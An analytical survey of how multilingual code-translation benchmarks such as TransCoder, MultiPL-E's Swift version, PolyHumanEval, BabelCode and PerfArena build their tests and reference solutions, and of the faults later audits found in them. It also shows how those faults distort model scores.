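A solution may be missing because the model was too weak to solve the problem in that language, or because the conversion produced tests that no correct program can pass. The counts don't show which. A translation benchmark that uses only problems with solutions in both languages will also tend to drop the harder problems.

Athiwaratkun and colleagues test translation by putting the source solution before the ordinary prompt, so the model still sees the problem description. Zheng and colleagues leave the description out. Including the source program helps. A model trained only on Java solved 36% of the Java problems with a Python solution in the prompt and 20% without one.

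### Conversion with a model's help

*A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) builds the MultiOOP benchmark from 431 Python problems about classes and inheritance. A rule-based converter translates the problems into C++, Java, C#, PHP and JavaScript, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes extra tests and judges the results.

Before converting anything, Wang and colleagues removed 164 of the 431 problems because these depend on Python libraries or on lists that they considered hard to reproduce in languages such as Java and C++. This avoids some bad translations, but it also removes some of the cases in which languages differ most. The filter looks stricter than necessary. One excluded problem groups anagrams and returns a list of lists of words, which Java and C++ can both represent without much trouble.

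To add tests, they give GPT-4o the Python solution and some existing tests and ask for new ones. They run each new test against the Python solution, keep 18 that pass for each problem, and convert those into the other languages. This removes tests in which GPT-4o predicted the wrong output, but if the Python solution has a bug, it also removes correct tests and keeps tests that repeat the bug. A test that relies on a peculiarity of Python, such as its rounding rule, also passes and then goes into the C++ version.

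As Wang and colleagues added tests, the scores of two models fell, then leveled off at about 15 tests. They take this as a sign that using more tests makes the score more reliable. More tests probably do reduce accidental passes, but scores also level off when new tests repeat what the old ones cover.

To check the conversion, they asked GPT-4o whether each translation was equivalent to its original and had two professional programmers score the same pairs. For C++, GPT-4o accepted 99.63% of the 267 translations, which means it rejected one. The programmers' average was 98.88%, or three rejections. For C#, both figures were 98.13%, or five rejections. GPT-4o could answer only 1 or 0, so it gave no inputs that anyone could run to expose a difference between the programs.

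MultiOOP also has a stricter score, pass@o, which counts a program as correct only if it passes the tests and contains the class and function names given in the description. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini solved 58.9% of the Python problems under the ordinary pass@1 score and 48.1% under pass@o. In PHP, the figures were 57.6% and 4.4%. Wang and colleagues conclude from such gaps that models don't fully understand object-oriented programming.

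The PHP gap may instead arise because the converted text-matching rule is too strict about PHP declarations and rejects good programs. If a test creates an object of the class and calls its public function, any program that passes must already have those names right, so the rule could reject it only over its private functions or the exact wording of its declarations. However, another model, StarCoder2, scored 3.9% on both measures in PHP, which counts against this explanation because at least some programs satisfied the rule.

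### Faults in the Swift versions

*SwiftEval* (Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova, 2025) audits the Swift versions of several of these benchmarks. Swift is Apple's statically typed programming language. The paper argues for its own benchmark of 28 hand-written Swift problems, but anyone with a Swift compiler can check its examples.

| Benchmark | Fault in the Swift version | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-XL | Arguments have the catch-all type `AnyHashable` | 27% of problems |
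| MultiPL-E, from HumanEval | No model ever solved the problem | 8 problems |
| MultiPL-E, from MBPP | Critical faults with tuples | 10% of problems |

HumanEval-XL combines 12 programming languages with descriptions in 23 human languages. Swift's `AnyHashable` type can hold a number, a string or many other kinds of value, so Swift doesn't allow arithmetic on it directly. If `incr_list` took a list of `AnyHashable` values, a programmer would have to convert each element to a number before adding 1, and decide what to do with strings, which the Python function doesn't require. Petrukha and colleagues found that the translations also ignore Swift's optional values, so models return the text "none" where a Swift programmer would return `nil`.

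No model solved eight of the MultiPL-E problems, and Petrukha and colleagues traced these failures to causes such as invalid signatures and mismatched tests. One signature uses `operator` as an argument label, although it is a reserved word in Swift. Another problem asks for the nearest integer, and its tests expect Python's rule for halves, under which 8.5 rounds to 8, while Swift's `round` gives 9. A model could still pass by imitating Python's rule, but the request for the nearest integer doesn't specify that rule. If the Swift set has 158 problems, as EvalScope lists, the eight unsolved ones limit every model's score to about 95%.

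One of the tuple faults makes a problem impossible to solve in Swift. The problem asks for a function that turns an array of integers into a tuple. A Python tuple can have any length, but a Swift tuple's type fixes its number of elements, so no single Swift function can return tuples of different lengths to match the arrays it receives. The JavaScript version is still solvable because its compiler turns tuples into arrays, but this looser conversion loses the distinction between tuples and lists, which the Swift version keeps.

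Petrukha and colleagues blame the practice of translating Python problems with language models. This is mistaken for MultiPL-E, whose compilers use fixed rules. A more direct cause is that nobody had to write a Swift solution. Anyone who tried would have found the reserved word and the impossible tuple when the Swift compiler rejected the program.

Petrukha and colleagues point to similar complaints about other languages, including one from the HumanEval.jl project, whose makers found MultiPL-E's Julia prompts inaccurate and unidiomatic. Faulty signatures are a particular problem in languages with strict compilers. Even on Petrukha and colleagues' own hand-written problems, 12,518 of the 14,671 failed programs didn't compile, so their behavior was never tested.

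## What happens when the reference solutions themselves disagree?

The TransCoder test set is the best-documented case of a benchmark whose reference solutions disagree. Researchers at Facebook made it in 2020 to evaluate TransCoder, their model for translating between C++, Java and Python. They collected existing solutions from GeeksforGeeks, a website with programming problems solved in several languages, and treated the three solutions to each problem as equivalent. Davis (2020), in *The test set for the TransCoder system*, quotes their statement that these functions "return the same output" and use similar algorithms. Later audits found that many of them return different outputs.

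The set has 948 problems, of which 568 have tests in at least one language. Each test runs ten inputs.

### The reference solution as oracle

To score a translation from C++ to Python, the test harness takes these steps:

1. It loads the benchmark's own Python solution, called `f_gold`.
2. It loads the model's Python translation, called `f_filled`.
3. It runs both on the ten inputs.
4. It passes the translation if the outputs match on all ten.

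The harness checks the model's translation against the Python reference solution and never runs the C++ program that the model translated. The test is therefore meaningful only if the Python solution is equivalent to the C++ program. If it isn't, a faithful translation fails when any of the ten test inputs exposes the difference, while a translation with the same mistake as the Python solution passes.

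One C++ function in the set finds the smallest of three positive integers using division instead of comparison. In *ExeCoder*, a paper about a translation model, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) print it beside a Python version they present as correct. The table traces both programs with `x` = 5, `y` = 3 and `z` = 4.

| C++ | Result | Python | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if (!(y / x))` | 3 / 5 is 0, so the condition is true | `if not (y / x):` | 3 / 5 is 0.6, so the condition is false |
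| `return (!(y / z)) ? y : z;` | 3 / 4 is 0, so it returns `y`, which is 3 | `return y if not (y / z) else z` | Skipped |
| `return (!(x / z)) ? x : z;` | Not reached | `return x if not (x / z) else z` | 5 / 4 is 1.25, so it returns `z`, which is 4 |

The C++ program works because integer division gives 0 whenever the first number is smaller than the second, and C++ treats 0 as false. Python's `/` keeps the fraction, so the quotient of two positive integers is never 0. The Python function therefore returns `z` for any three positive integers. Replacing `/` with `//` fixes it.

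With this Python program as the reference, a correct translation would fail every test in which `x` or `y` is smaller than `z`. A function that always returns `z` would pass all ten tests.

Davis pointed out that using the original program as the oracle would avoid this problem. Davis guessed that TransCoder used reference solutions so it could compare computational accuracy with BLEU, which requires them.

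### What the audits found

Davis's own complaint was about what the test set left out. The Java file had 868 functions (the TransCoder paper gave 852), and the Python versions averaged about 11 lines. None of them defined a class, and they rarely called one another. Of the first 100 Java functions, 45 used only features taught in the first month or so of a programming course, such as integers, arrays, loops and basic arithmetic.

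Davis didn't check whether the solutions agreed, and expected these elementary features to be easy to translate because the three languages handle them similarly. Davis was mostly right, but basic arithmetic includes division, which caused more than 60 of the wrong reference solutions that the next audit found.

In *Explain-then-Translate*, Tang, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) cleaned the C++-to-Python translation problems and judged more than a quarter of them faulty.

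| Fault | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| Wrong Python reference solution | More than 100, including more than 60 with integer-division mistakes |
| Exact comparison of numbers that can differ by rounding | More than 40 |
| Exact comparison of placeholder values | About 12 |
| Meaningless test inputs | 7 |
| Wrong or non-standard C++ program | About 5 |

If no program has more than one of these faults, about 165 of the 567 programs that Tang and colleagues scored (29%) have one.

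The other wrong references had incorrect ranges, bad indentation, undefined variables or missing return statements. A Python function without a return statement returns `None`, so if outputs are compared exactly with those of such a reference, a correct translation fails and a function that does nothing passes.

The placeholder faults come from a common habit in C++. A program that looks for a minimum often starts with the largest 32-bit integer, 2147483647, and replaces it when it finds something smaller. If it finds nothing smaller, it returns 2147483647. Python has no single equivalent of this constant, so translators choose different large values. When normalising outputs, Tang and colleagues decided to count these values as the same answer, although strict equivalence would require 2147483647.

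Their repairs also made some tests looser. For rounding differences, they borrowed a rule that other TransCoder tests already used. With $g$ as the reference's output and $t$ as the translation's, the two match if

$$\left|\,1-\frac{|g|+10^{-7}}{|t|+10^{-7}}\,\right| < 0.001.$$

The rule ignores signs, so −5 matches 5. It also accepts errors of up to about 0.1%, so 1,000,500 matches 1,000,000, which is too loose for a function that counts something. In the placeholder cases, any two outputs above 100 million match. These changes remove false failures but can let incorrect translations pass.

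Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models*, cleaned all three languages. They had noticed that many of GPT-3.5's apparent failures came from the benchmark. Four of them, each with more than three years of programming experience, corrected the dataset by hand, and two people cross-checked every correction. They found 252 errors in the 568 problems with tests:

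| Language | Problems with tests | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 464 | 132 |
| C++ | 467 | 62 |
| Java | 482 | 58 |

More than half of the errors were in Python. Division probably explains part of this, because C++ and Java use the same operator for integer division and Python uses a different one. The 252 errors include faulty tests, programs that didn't compile or run, and solutions with different logic, so 252 isn't a count of wrong reference solutions.

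The two audits roughly agree about Python, but neither proves that the remaining references are right. Tang and colleagues say they fixed only the faults they noticed, and that they often saw errors in the Java programs they sampled too. A search that starts from failed translations is also more likely to find references that reject correct programs than references that accept wrong ones.

### The effect on scores

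GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from early 2023, scored 80.8% on translation from C++ to Python with the original set and 90% after Tang and colleagues repaired it. The share of failed translations nearly halved, from 19.2% to 10%. The model is long out of date, but the result shows how much of a published error rate can come from the benchmark.

The gain is a net figure, because correcting a reference also turns some false passes into failures. Tang and colleagues tried six ways of prompting the model, and the gain ranged from 7 to 10.4 percentage points. On the original set, the highest-scoring prompt (81.7%) asked the model to explain the program first and gave it the reference solution's signature, while on the repaired set the highest score (90.8%) came from direct translation with a typed signature. Repairs can therefore reorder close results, but the differences between the top prompts are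 small and rest on one translation per program, so they don't establish which prompt is better.

Tang and colleagues also suspected that GPT-3.5 had trained on the test set, because it could often write a whole program from the signature alone. A model that has memorised a wrong reference solution passes the original test and fails the repaired one.

They decided that the repaired set was too easy and moved to problems from MultiPL-E, for which they released the missing reference solutions.

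### Repairing a translation against a faulty test

Some translation methods run the tests, show the model any errors and ask it to try again. One of these, self-debug, raised the score of OpenAI's Codex from 80.4% to 92.5% on the original C++-to-Python set. Tang and colleagues infer that part of this gain came from over-correction, their term for changing correct translations to match wrong references.

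Yang and colleagues print an expression from the set that shows how this can happen. The C++ program returns `(b/m-1)*(b/m)/2`, where `b` and `m` are integers. With `b` = 10 and `m` = 3, `b/m` is 3 and the result is 3. A faithful Python translation uses `//` and also returns 3. If the Python reference uses `/`, it returns about 3.89, and the harness reports a mismatch. If the model then replaces `//` with `/`, the translation passes and the score rises, but only because the translation no longer does what the C++ program does.

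The numbers fit this explanation. If self-debug was scored on the same 567 programs, a 92.5% score means only about 43 translations failed. The set has more than 100 wrong references, so roughly 60 or more translations must have passed against a wrong one.

Some translations that passed against a faulty reference may still be faithful to the source. With `b` = 12 and `m` = 3, the C++ expression gives 6 and the faulty Python one gives 6.0, which Python treats as equal, so a wrong reference does no harm if all ten inputs are like this. Tang and colleagues didn't measure self-debug on the repaired set. Rescoring its final translations with corrected references would show how many were unfaithful.

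Yang and colleagues' own method, UniTrans, also repairs translations after running tests, but it takes the expected outputs from the source program. A wrong reference solution in the target language therefore can't cause a bad repair.

### Later versions of the test set

In 2025, he and colleagues made another version, TransCoder-test-X, by fixing three kinds of fault by hand in the original 948 problems. First, some C++ tests could pass data only to functions that take arrays, so a translation that used a vector, C++'s resizable list, failed even if its logic was correct. Second, some reference solutions had mismatched return types. A C++ function that checks divisibility by 7 returned 1 or 0, while its Java counterpart returned true or false. A faithful Java translation of the C++ therefore returned an integer, which Java can't compare with the reference's Boolean value. Third, some test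 code contained simple errors, such as an extra comma.

All three repairs prevent false failures. He et al. don't say how many errors they fixed or how many, if any, remain, and they don't list wrong Python solutions among their repairs. Their faulty Python version of the smallest-number function suggests they could have missed such mistakes. GPT-3.5 averaged 73.3% on translations into Python from C++ and Java, versus 87.1% from C++ to Python on Yang et al.'s cleaned set. The prompts and source languages differ, so this gap is only weak evidence that wrong references remain.

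The cleaned versions also differ in which inputs count as valid. One C++ function reads a large number from a string and converts each character to a digit by subtracting the code for `0`. Given letters, it still calculates a result, whereas a Python translation that uses `int` raises an error, so He and colleagues treat the translation as wrong. Tang and colleagues regard letters as meaningless input for functions like this and replaced them in the tests. Their choice seems more sensible for a function that expects a number, but the original problems don't specify which inputs are valid, so neither choice is simply a correction.

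In *TRACE*, Gong, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for the speed and memory use of translated programs. They started from Yang and colleagues' version, which they describe as high-quality, and generated large inputs to slow the programs down. They kept an input only if the C++, Java and Python references all ran on it without an error and returned the same output.

This filter is reasonable for measuring speed, but it discards evidence that the references disagree. If the C++ solution overflows on a large input and the Python one doesn't, the filter removes the input that exposed the difference and corrects neither solution. Of 2,828 translation tasks, 362 ended up with no valid set of large inputs. Gong and colleagues don't break these down by cause, so we can't tell how many resulted from disagreement between references.

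They also removed 217 tasks that none of 28 models solved on the original tests:

| Target language | Unsolved tasks, by source language |
|---|---|
| C++ | 20 from Java, 87 from Python |
| Java | 14 from C++, 35 from Python |
| Python | 32 from C++, 29 from Java |

Tasks with the same target language share a reference solution and tests, so a faulty reference should usually cause failures from both source languages. Most of the 87 failures from Python to C++ must therefore have another cause, probably that Python programs often don't declare their types. The similar failure counts for translation into Python are more suspicious, because we would expect them if about 30 Python references or tests were still faulty, though some of these functions may be hard to translate. Gong and colleagues count the tasks they removed but not the faulty references.

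The cleaned 568 problems reappeared in August 2026 as TransCoder-Uni. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*, used them as one of three benchmarks to compare 11 models and methods. Their main findings are about errors in the translations and don't include a count of errors left in the references. They classified 570 failed translations of single functions from two of the benchmarks and attributed 27.5% to logical errors. A faithful translation that failed because the reference was wrong could be counted as a logical error unless the people classifying it noticed.

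Fan and colleagues also list the benchmarks that earlier methods used. InterTrans, from 2025, still used the original TransCoder test set, while ExeCoder used TransCoder-test-X and UniTrans used the cleaned 568 problems. Their scores therefore aren't directly comparable, even for the same language pair.

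## How does generating tests from metadata work, and what does it guarantee?

In the TransCoder set, the Python reference solution supplied the right answers for every translation into Python, so a mistake in it went straight into the scores. Another way is to record the right answers once, outside any programming language, and have a program write each language's tests from that record. Tao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Potential of Large Language Models in Code Translation*, built PolyHumanEval this way. It carries all 164 HumanEval problems into 14 languages, including Dart, Kotlin, Scala and Swift. For each problem, they:

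1. write the function's signature in standard types that are the same for all languages;
2. list the test inputs and their expected outputs;
3. run a rule-based tool that prints a test program in each language;
4. write a solution by hand in each language and have it peer-reviewed;
5. run every solution against its test program.

Each problem's metadata consists of its signature, inputs and expected outputs. Every problem has a reference solution in all 14 languages (2,296 solutions in total), so any language can be the source, which gives 182 translation directions.

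HumanEval suits this method because, as Cassano and colleagues point out, its functions take and return plain data. A function that takes another function as its argument would be much harder to record.

The tool's rules also produce the target-language signature included in the model's prompt. Adding this signature raised the average accuracy of the 2023 model CodeLlama-13B by 3.7 percentage points for translation into Python and 3.5 points for translation out of it. Some of that gain probably comes from programs that the test program couldn't otherwise have called because of a mismatched name or type.

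### A worked example

Take an invented problem: divide every number in a list of rows by ten and, if the caller gives a limit, replace any larger result with the limit. Its metadata could look like this:

```
name:    tenths
inputs:  rows:  list<list<double>>
         limit: optional<double>
output:  list<list<double>>

test 1:  [[1.0, 3.0], []], null   ->  [[0.1, 0.3], []]
test 2:  [[1.0, 3.0]], 0.2        ->  [[0.1, 0.2]]
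```

The tool needs a rule for writing each standard type in each language:

| | Python | Java | Go | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list<list<double>>` | `list[list[float]]` | `List<List<Double>>` | `[][]float64` | `Vec<Vec<f64>>` |
| `optional<double>` | `Optional[float]` | `Double` | `*float64` | `Option<f64>` |
| No limit | `None` | `null` | `nil` | `None` |
| A limit of 0.2 | `0.2` | `0.2` | a pointer to a variable that holds 0.2 | `Some(0.2)` |

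The optional value takes the most care. Java's `double` and Go's `float64` can't represent a missing value, so the tool has to use Java's object type `Double` and a Go pointer. If it wrote 0 for a missing limit instead, the function couldn't distinguish "no limit" from "a limit of zero".

With these rules, the tool can print test 1 in all four languages:

```
Python  assert same(tenths([[1.0, 3.0], []], None),
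                    [[0.1, 0.3], []])

Java    check(same(tenths(List.of(List.of(1.0, 3.0), List.of()), null),
                   List.of(List.of(0.1, 0.3), List.of())));

Go      check(same(tenths([][]float64{{1.0, 3.0}, {}}, nil),
                   [][]float64{{0.1, 0.3}, {}}))

Rust    assert!(same(&tenths(vec![vec![1.0, 3.0], vec![]], None),
                     &vec![vec![0.1, 0.3], vec![]]));
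```

The function `same` compares the result with the expected output. The tool needs its own comparison function because built-in comparison differs between languages. Python and Rust compare nested lists by content with `==`. In Java, `==` checks whether two lists are the same object, and Go doesn't allow `==` between slices.

Java's `.equals` and Go's `reflect.DeepEqual` compare contents, but `reflect.DeepEqual` treats an empty slice and a nil slice as different. If a Go solution declares each new row without a value and then appends results to it, a row with no results stays nil. That solution would fail test 1, although it is correct by any reasonable reading of the problem.

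The built-in comparisons are also exact, which causes trouble with fractions. If `x` is a variable that holds 3.0, then in all four languages `x / 10.0` gives 0.3 and `x * 0.1` gives 0.30000000000000004. An exact comparison would accept a solution that divides and reject one that multiplies. The tool can avoid both problems by checking the length of each list and then allowing a small difference between numbers. In Python:

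```python
def same(a, b):
    if isinstance(b, list):
        return len(a) == len(b) and all(same(x, y) for x, y in zip(a, b))
    return abs(a - b) <= 1e-6
```

A fixed tolerance, here one millionth, doesn't suit numbers of every size. If the expected output is 0.0000001, this function also accepts 0. At around a hundred trillion, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 0.016 apart, so the tolerance has the same effect as an exact comparison.

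The way the tool writes inputs can also affect whether a solution passes. Java's `List.of` creates lists that a program can't change, so a Java solution that divides the numbers inside the caller's rows would crash, while a Python solution that does the same would pass. The problem description should determine whether a solution may change the caller's data, and the rule should be the same in every language.

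### What a passing solution establishes

If all 14 solutions pass, they agree with one another on the recorded inputs, and 14 runs are enough to show this for all 91 pairs of languages. Where the comparison has a tolerance, the agreement is slightly looser. If two solutions return $p$ and $q$, and each is within $\varepsilon$ of the expected output $y$, then

$$|p-q| \le |p-y| + |y-q| \le 2\varepsilon.$$

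Running the solutions also shows that each problem is solvable in each language, which MultiPL-E's converted tests don't establish.

Passing doesn't show that the solutions agree on any other input. Suppose the Python solution to `tenths` applies the limit only `if limit:`, while the Java solution checks `limit != null`. Both solutions pass both tests, but Python treats 0.0 as false, so the Python solution ignores a limit of 0. Given `[[1.0]]` and a limit of 0, it returns `[[0.1]]`, while the Java solution returns `[[0.0]]`.

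Tao and colleagues describe the tests in different languages as "completely equivalent". This is fair if the tool's rules are right, but it applies only to the tests, not to the solutions. They criticize HumanEvalPack for not ensuring that its solutions are equivalent, yet PolyHumanEval relies on the same kinds of evidence, human checking and a limited number of tests. Its real advantage is that nobody has to copy the tests by hand 13 times. Peer review can catch only the mistakes that a reader can detect in code, and Tao and colleagues don't report how many their reviewers found.

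Shared metadata also changes how mistakes spread. A wrong expected output or standard type, such as a list of integers for a function that should also accept fractions, affects one problem in all 14 languages. A wrong rule for writing a type in Java can affect every Java problem that uses that type.

Suppose people make a mistake in 1% of the test sets or metadata records they write. If they write all 2,296 test sets by hand, about 23 will be wrong, and these may cluster in the languages they know least. If they write 164 metadata records instead, one or two will be wrong, but each wrong record produces faulty tests in 14 languages, so the expected number of faulty test sets is still about 23. However, faults from metadata affect all languages equally, so they distort comparisons between languages less, and correcting one record fixes 14 test sets.

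Running the reference solutions catches many of these mistakes. If someone types 0.03 instead of 0.3 as an expected output, every correct solution fails, and the cause is easy to find. A mistake that the solutions share is much harder to notice. If the expected outputs come from running a faulty Python solution, a Java programmer whose correct solution fails may assume the Java is wrong and change it to match. All 14 solutions can then pass with the same wrong answer.

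### Does filtering by execution help?

Tao and colleagues also used their tool to filter training data, and the results give some evidence that running tests removes harmful translations. They asked CodeLlama-13B to write 20,000 Python functions with five tests each, and kept the 3,915 functions that passed. The model then translated these into Go, and the tool converted the Python tests so that they could check the Go versions. They trained the model further on three sets of Python–Go pairs and measured its accuracy on PolyHumanEval:

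| Extra training data | Pairs | Python to Go | Python to 13 languages, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.54% | 66.93% |
| Unchecked, one translation per function | 3,915 | 58.54% | 66.89% |
| Checked, one translation per function | 2,407 | 62.20% | 70.03% |
| Checked, up to five attempts per function | 3,224 | 67.07% | 71.43% |

The smaller checked set did better than the larger unchecked one, so size can't explain the gain. Both sets came from one translation per function at the same, nearly deterministic setting, so the unchecked set is probably the 2,407 checked pairs plus 1,508 that failed. Adding the failed pairs seems to have cancelled the whole benefit.

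The cause of the further gain from five attempts is less clear. That set has 817 more pairs, and its translations are probably more varied and cover harder functions, so the checking may not have contributed to this further gain.

The average covers 2,132 translations, so the rise from 66.93% to 70.03% means about 66 more pass. But Python-to-Rust accuracy fell from 59.15% to 57.93% with the five-attempt set, and Go-to-Python accuracy fell with all three sets.

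The experiment is weak evidence that the pairs that passed were equivalent, since each had only about five tests, written by a fairly weak model. It also doesn't show why the failed pairs did harm. If most of the 1,508 Go programs didn't compile, filtering with a compiler alone might have produced much of the gain. A current model would write far fewer failing translations, so filtering might make less difference to its training.

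### Problems that don't fit the metadata

A benchmark can include only what its metadata can express. *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution* (Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced BabelCode, which converts several benchmarks into 14 languages. BabelCode records each problem's types in its own small notation and, for each language, fills in the values in a template test program. The notation has lists, sets, maps and simple values such as integers and strings, but no optional type, so it couldn't express the limit in `tenths`.

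It doesn't have tuples either. One HumanEval function deletes certain characters from a string and returns a tuple with the new string and a Boolean indicating whether that string is a palindrome. Orlanski and colleagues changed the function to return a list of two strings, with `"True"` or `"False"` as the second. They updated the description but not the worked examples, which still show a tuple with a Boolean. A Python program that follows the examples fails the new tests. All languages share the new version of the problem, so their scores on it can be compared with one another, but not with scores on the original HumanEval.

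BabelCode keeps 161 of the 164 HumanEval problems. The test for one problem that Orlanski and colleagues list as incompatible encodes 100 random strings, decodes them and checks that they match the originals. That test has no fixed list of inputs and outputs to record. PolyHumanEval keeps all 164 problems, so Tao and colleagues presumably replaced this test with fixed examples, which are easier to convert but cover fewer strings.

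A small technical choice in how BabelCode compares outputs can affect one language more than others. BabelCode allows a difference of $10^{-6}$ for single-precision numbers and $10^{-9}$ for double-precision ones, and it distinguishes the two by counting decimal places. How strict a test is therefore depends partly on how many decimal places its author wrote.

C# doesn't compare nested structures by content by default, so BabelCode turns both values into JSON, a standard text format for data, and checks that the two texts match exactly. If it does this for lists of fractions, a C# solution to `tenths` that multiplies by 0.1 would fail because its text contains 0.30000000000000004, even though a single number with the same error would pass.

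Orlanski and colleagues also test the generator. Their test suite runs the generated code in each language and checks that it compiles and compares values correctly. Where a language has no reference solution, they run a stand-in function that returns a value of the right type. This would catch an invalid signature, such as the one with a reserved word in MultiPL-E's Swift version, but it wouldn't show that a correct solution can pass.

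### Converting everything by rule

In *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026), Yuki, Zeng and colleagues rely on rules at a much larger scale. Their system, NicheCodeTranslator, starts with 11,124 Python programs and uses MultiPL-E's rules to convert their signatures and tests into 24 other languages. A language model writes extra tests, but only in Python, and the researchers keep only the ones the Python solution passes. They infer the types from the values in the tests. A language model then translates each solution, and they keep only the translations that pass all the converted tests.

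A deterministic conversion rule can produce the same wrong result every time, as with MultiPL-E's impossible Swift tuples. Their claim that determinism makes a converted test "exactly as trustworthy as its Python original" is therefore too strong.

The rules also convert each test separately and drop any they can't convert. This is safer than guessing, but a program may then have fewer tests in one language than in another, so the test cases are no longer guaranteed to be the same in all languages.

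The share of programs for which the pipeline found a passing translation varies widely:

| Language | Programs converted | With a passing translation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 11,070 | 10,103 | 91.3% |
| Rust | 9,758 | 7,893 | 80.9% |
| Java | 10,045 | 7,445 | 74.1% |
| C# | 10,045 | 5,415 | 53.9% |
| OCaml | 9,767 | 3,889 | 39.8% |
| Ada | 10,011 | 1,596 | 15.9% |

A low share could mean that the model writes poor Ada or that many Ada tests are faulty. Handwritten Ada solutions would help to tell these apart, but none exist for these programs. HumanEval-X++, which Yuki and colleagues built with the same rules, has a similar gap. It takes source programs from HumanEval-X in six languages and tests translation into 25, so 19 target languages have no reference solution that had to pass the tests.

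Their Ruby results suggest that some failures have little to do with a program's meaning. The model that wrote the training programs produced a passing Ruby translation in 84.9% of cases, but only 2.3% of the labeled Ruby attempts by two smaller models passed. On HumanEval-X++, further training raised the larger model's Ruby score from 29.9% to 86.8%.

A model is unlikely to learn that much Ruby from one round of training. Yuki and colleagues found that more than half of the overall improvement came from fewer compilation errors, and they show a Julia program that failed because the model left out the final `end`. Ruby, Lua and Julia all close functions with `end` and are among the five languages they highlight for the largest gains. The model may have learned mainly to complete its programs in the form the harness expects. Perl, which uses braces, improved even more, so this can't be the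 whole explanation.

### Rewriting the tests by hand

In *On-Policy Optimization with Group Equivalent Preference for Multi-Programming Language Understanding*, Wu, Ming and colleagues (2025) describe their benchmark, CrossPLEval. They chose 119 algorithm problems in Python and rewrote the tests by hand in ten other languages instead of using conversion rules. Each problem has at least five tests. They also wrote 273 solutions in Java, Go and C++.

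A person writing tests by hand can notice that a Go function should return an error, which a fixed rule would miss. But they would have to write 1,190 sets of tests, and nothing ensures that the Haskell version of a test uses the same values as the PHP version. Seven of the languages also have no reference solutions to run the tests on. Wu and colleagues describe their solutions as equivalent without explaining how they checked this.

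They count 3,920 "independent coding problems", but these are 392 source programs, each paired with ten target languages, and the programs all solve the same 119 problems. The missing solutions also affect comparisons between source languages. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, translated 60 of 119 Python programs into PHP (50.4%) and 64 of 92 C++ programs (69.6%). If the 27 problems without a C++ solution are harder than average, they could account for much of the gap.

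### Reading inputs from a shared file

A benchmark can store test values in one file shared by all languages instead of printing them as code. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark that measures the speed, memory use and energy consumption of generated programs in seven languages. One of its two parts has 99 problems from the programming site LeetCode, with 9,188 test cases stored as JSON. Each language has a harness that reads the file, calls the solution and converts the output to a common form.

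Generating tests from metadata removes the risk that someone mistypes a value in one language, but the harness still has to convert the metadata's text into values. Python reads the integer 9007199254740993 from a JSON file exactly, while JavaScript's standard parser returns 9007199254740992, so the two programs receive different inputs from the same file. LeetCode's limits on input size make this case unlikely, and Rua and colleagues removed test cases that broke a problem's stated limits.

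Structures such as trees and linked lists need their own parsers. Rua and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, to write these and the rest of the harness. Models can get this kind of work wrong. Rabbi and colleagues found faulty conversion of Python tests to Java, among other failures, in translation experiments.

To catch such mistakes, Rua and colleagues ran the tests generated for the performance measurements on solutions known to be correct and solutions known to fail. They compared each verdict with that of LeetCode's judge and regenerated a test whenever the two disagreed. The reference solution in each language also had to pass all the validation cases.

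The failing solutions are a useful addition to PolyHumanEval's method. If a comparison function always returned true, every reference solution would pass, but a known wrong solution would also pass and expose the fault. How much this check can catch depends on the wrong solutions, which two small models wrote and which probably contain more obvious errors than a nearly correct translation would.

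The other part of PerfArena compares the printed output of ten larger programs with that of C++ reference programs. During early trials, Rua and colleagues found 15 rejected solutions whose output differed from the reference only in formatting, letter case or the order of lines. They also reviewed rejected programs during the main experiment, which led to 21 fixes, some to the comparison and some to the step that extracts code from a model's reply. The comparison now ignores extra spaces, and it ignores line order for programs whose output lines can come in any order.

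## Can a reader, human or model, judge equivalence?

Tests compare two solutions only on the inputs someone chose. A reader who compares the code can, in principle, notice a difference on any input, which is why some benchmark makers add peer review. A reviewer who knows that Java's integer division drops the fraction might question the averaging function without thinking of the input (−3, 0). But the same reviewer could easily approve the Java function for binomial coefficients, because it uses a standard method and goes wrong only when an intermediate product doesn't fit in 32 bits.

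### What published reviews report

For MBXP, Athiwaratkun and colleagues asked annotators who knew Java and JavaScript whether the converted problems were correct and clear. The annotators read each problem's description, signature and tests, and the researchers used their comments to improve the converter. In the final round, the annotators found no faults specific to the conversion. Almost all the faults they did find came from the original Python problems:

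- One description asks for the most common words in a list, but the expected outputs contain only the four most common.
- Another has a spelling mistake, "oth" for "0th".
- One test expects a null character as the first repeated character in `python`, a word with no repeated characters.

Athiwaratkun and colleagues conclude that the conversion adds no errors. The review supports this for Java and JavaScript, but it didn't cover the other languages or the reference solutions. A model wrote those solutions, and they were checked only by running the tests, so the review doesn't show whether they are equivalent. The paper's description of the review doesn't give the number of annotators, the number of problems each one read or how often the annotators agreed.

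Tao and colleagues had people review PolyHumanEval's solutions, but they describe the review in only part of one sentence. They don't report the number of reviewers, the agreement rate or the number of defects found. They also don't say whether reviewers compared each solution with the Python original or read it on its own. Reviewers who read only the solution could miss that it solves a slightly different problem, because it can still look sensible. Comparing all 2,132 new solutions with the originals would take about 178 hours at five minutes each.

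The TransCoder clean-up by Yang and colleagues is much better documented. Two people cross-checked every correction, and the team published a breakdown of the errors, so anyone can look up a correction and dispute it. Cross-checking can catch a bad correction, but it doesn't show how many errors everyone missed.

Human readers can disagree about equivalence, so one reader's approval is weak evidence when the case is difficult. In a study by Ibrahimzada and colleagues, two of the researchers independently reviewed translations on which MatchFixAgent and an existing validation method had disagreed. The study reports 83.7% agreement between the reviewers but also conflicting rulings in 18.6% of cases. These figures total more than 100%, but either way the reviewers disagreed on roughly one case in six. On translations where both tools had given the same verdict, the reviewers agreed 95.5% of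 the time. The first set was harder by design, and a benchmark's short functions should be easier to judge than code from real projects.

### What a review should report

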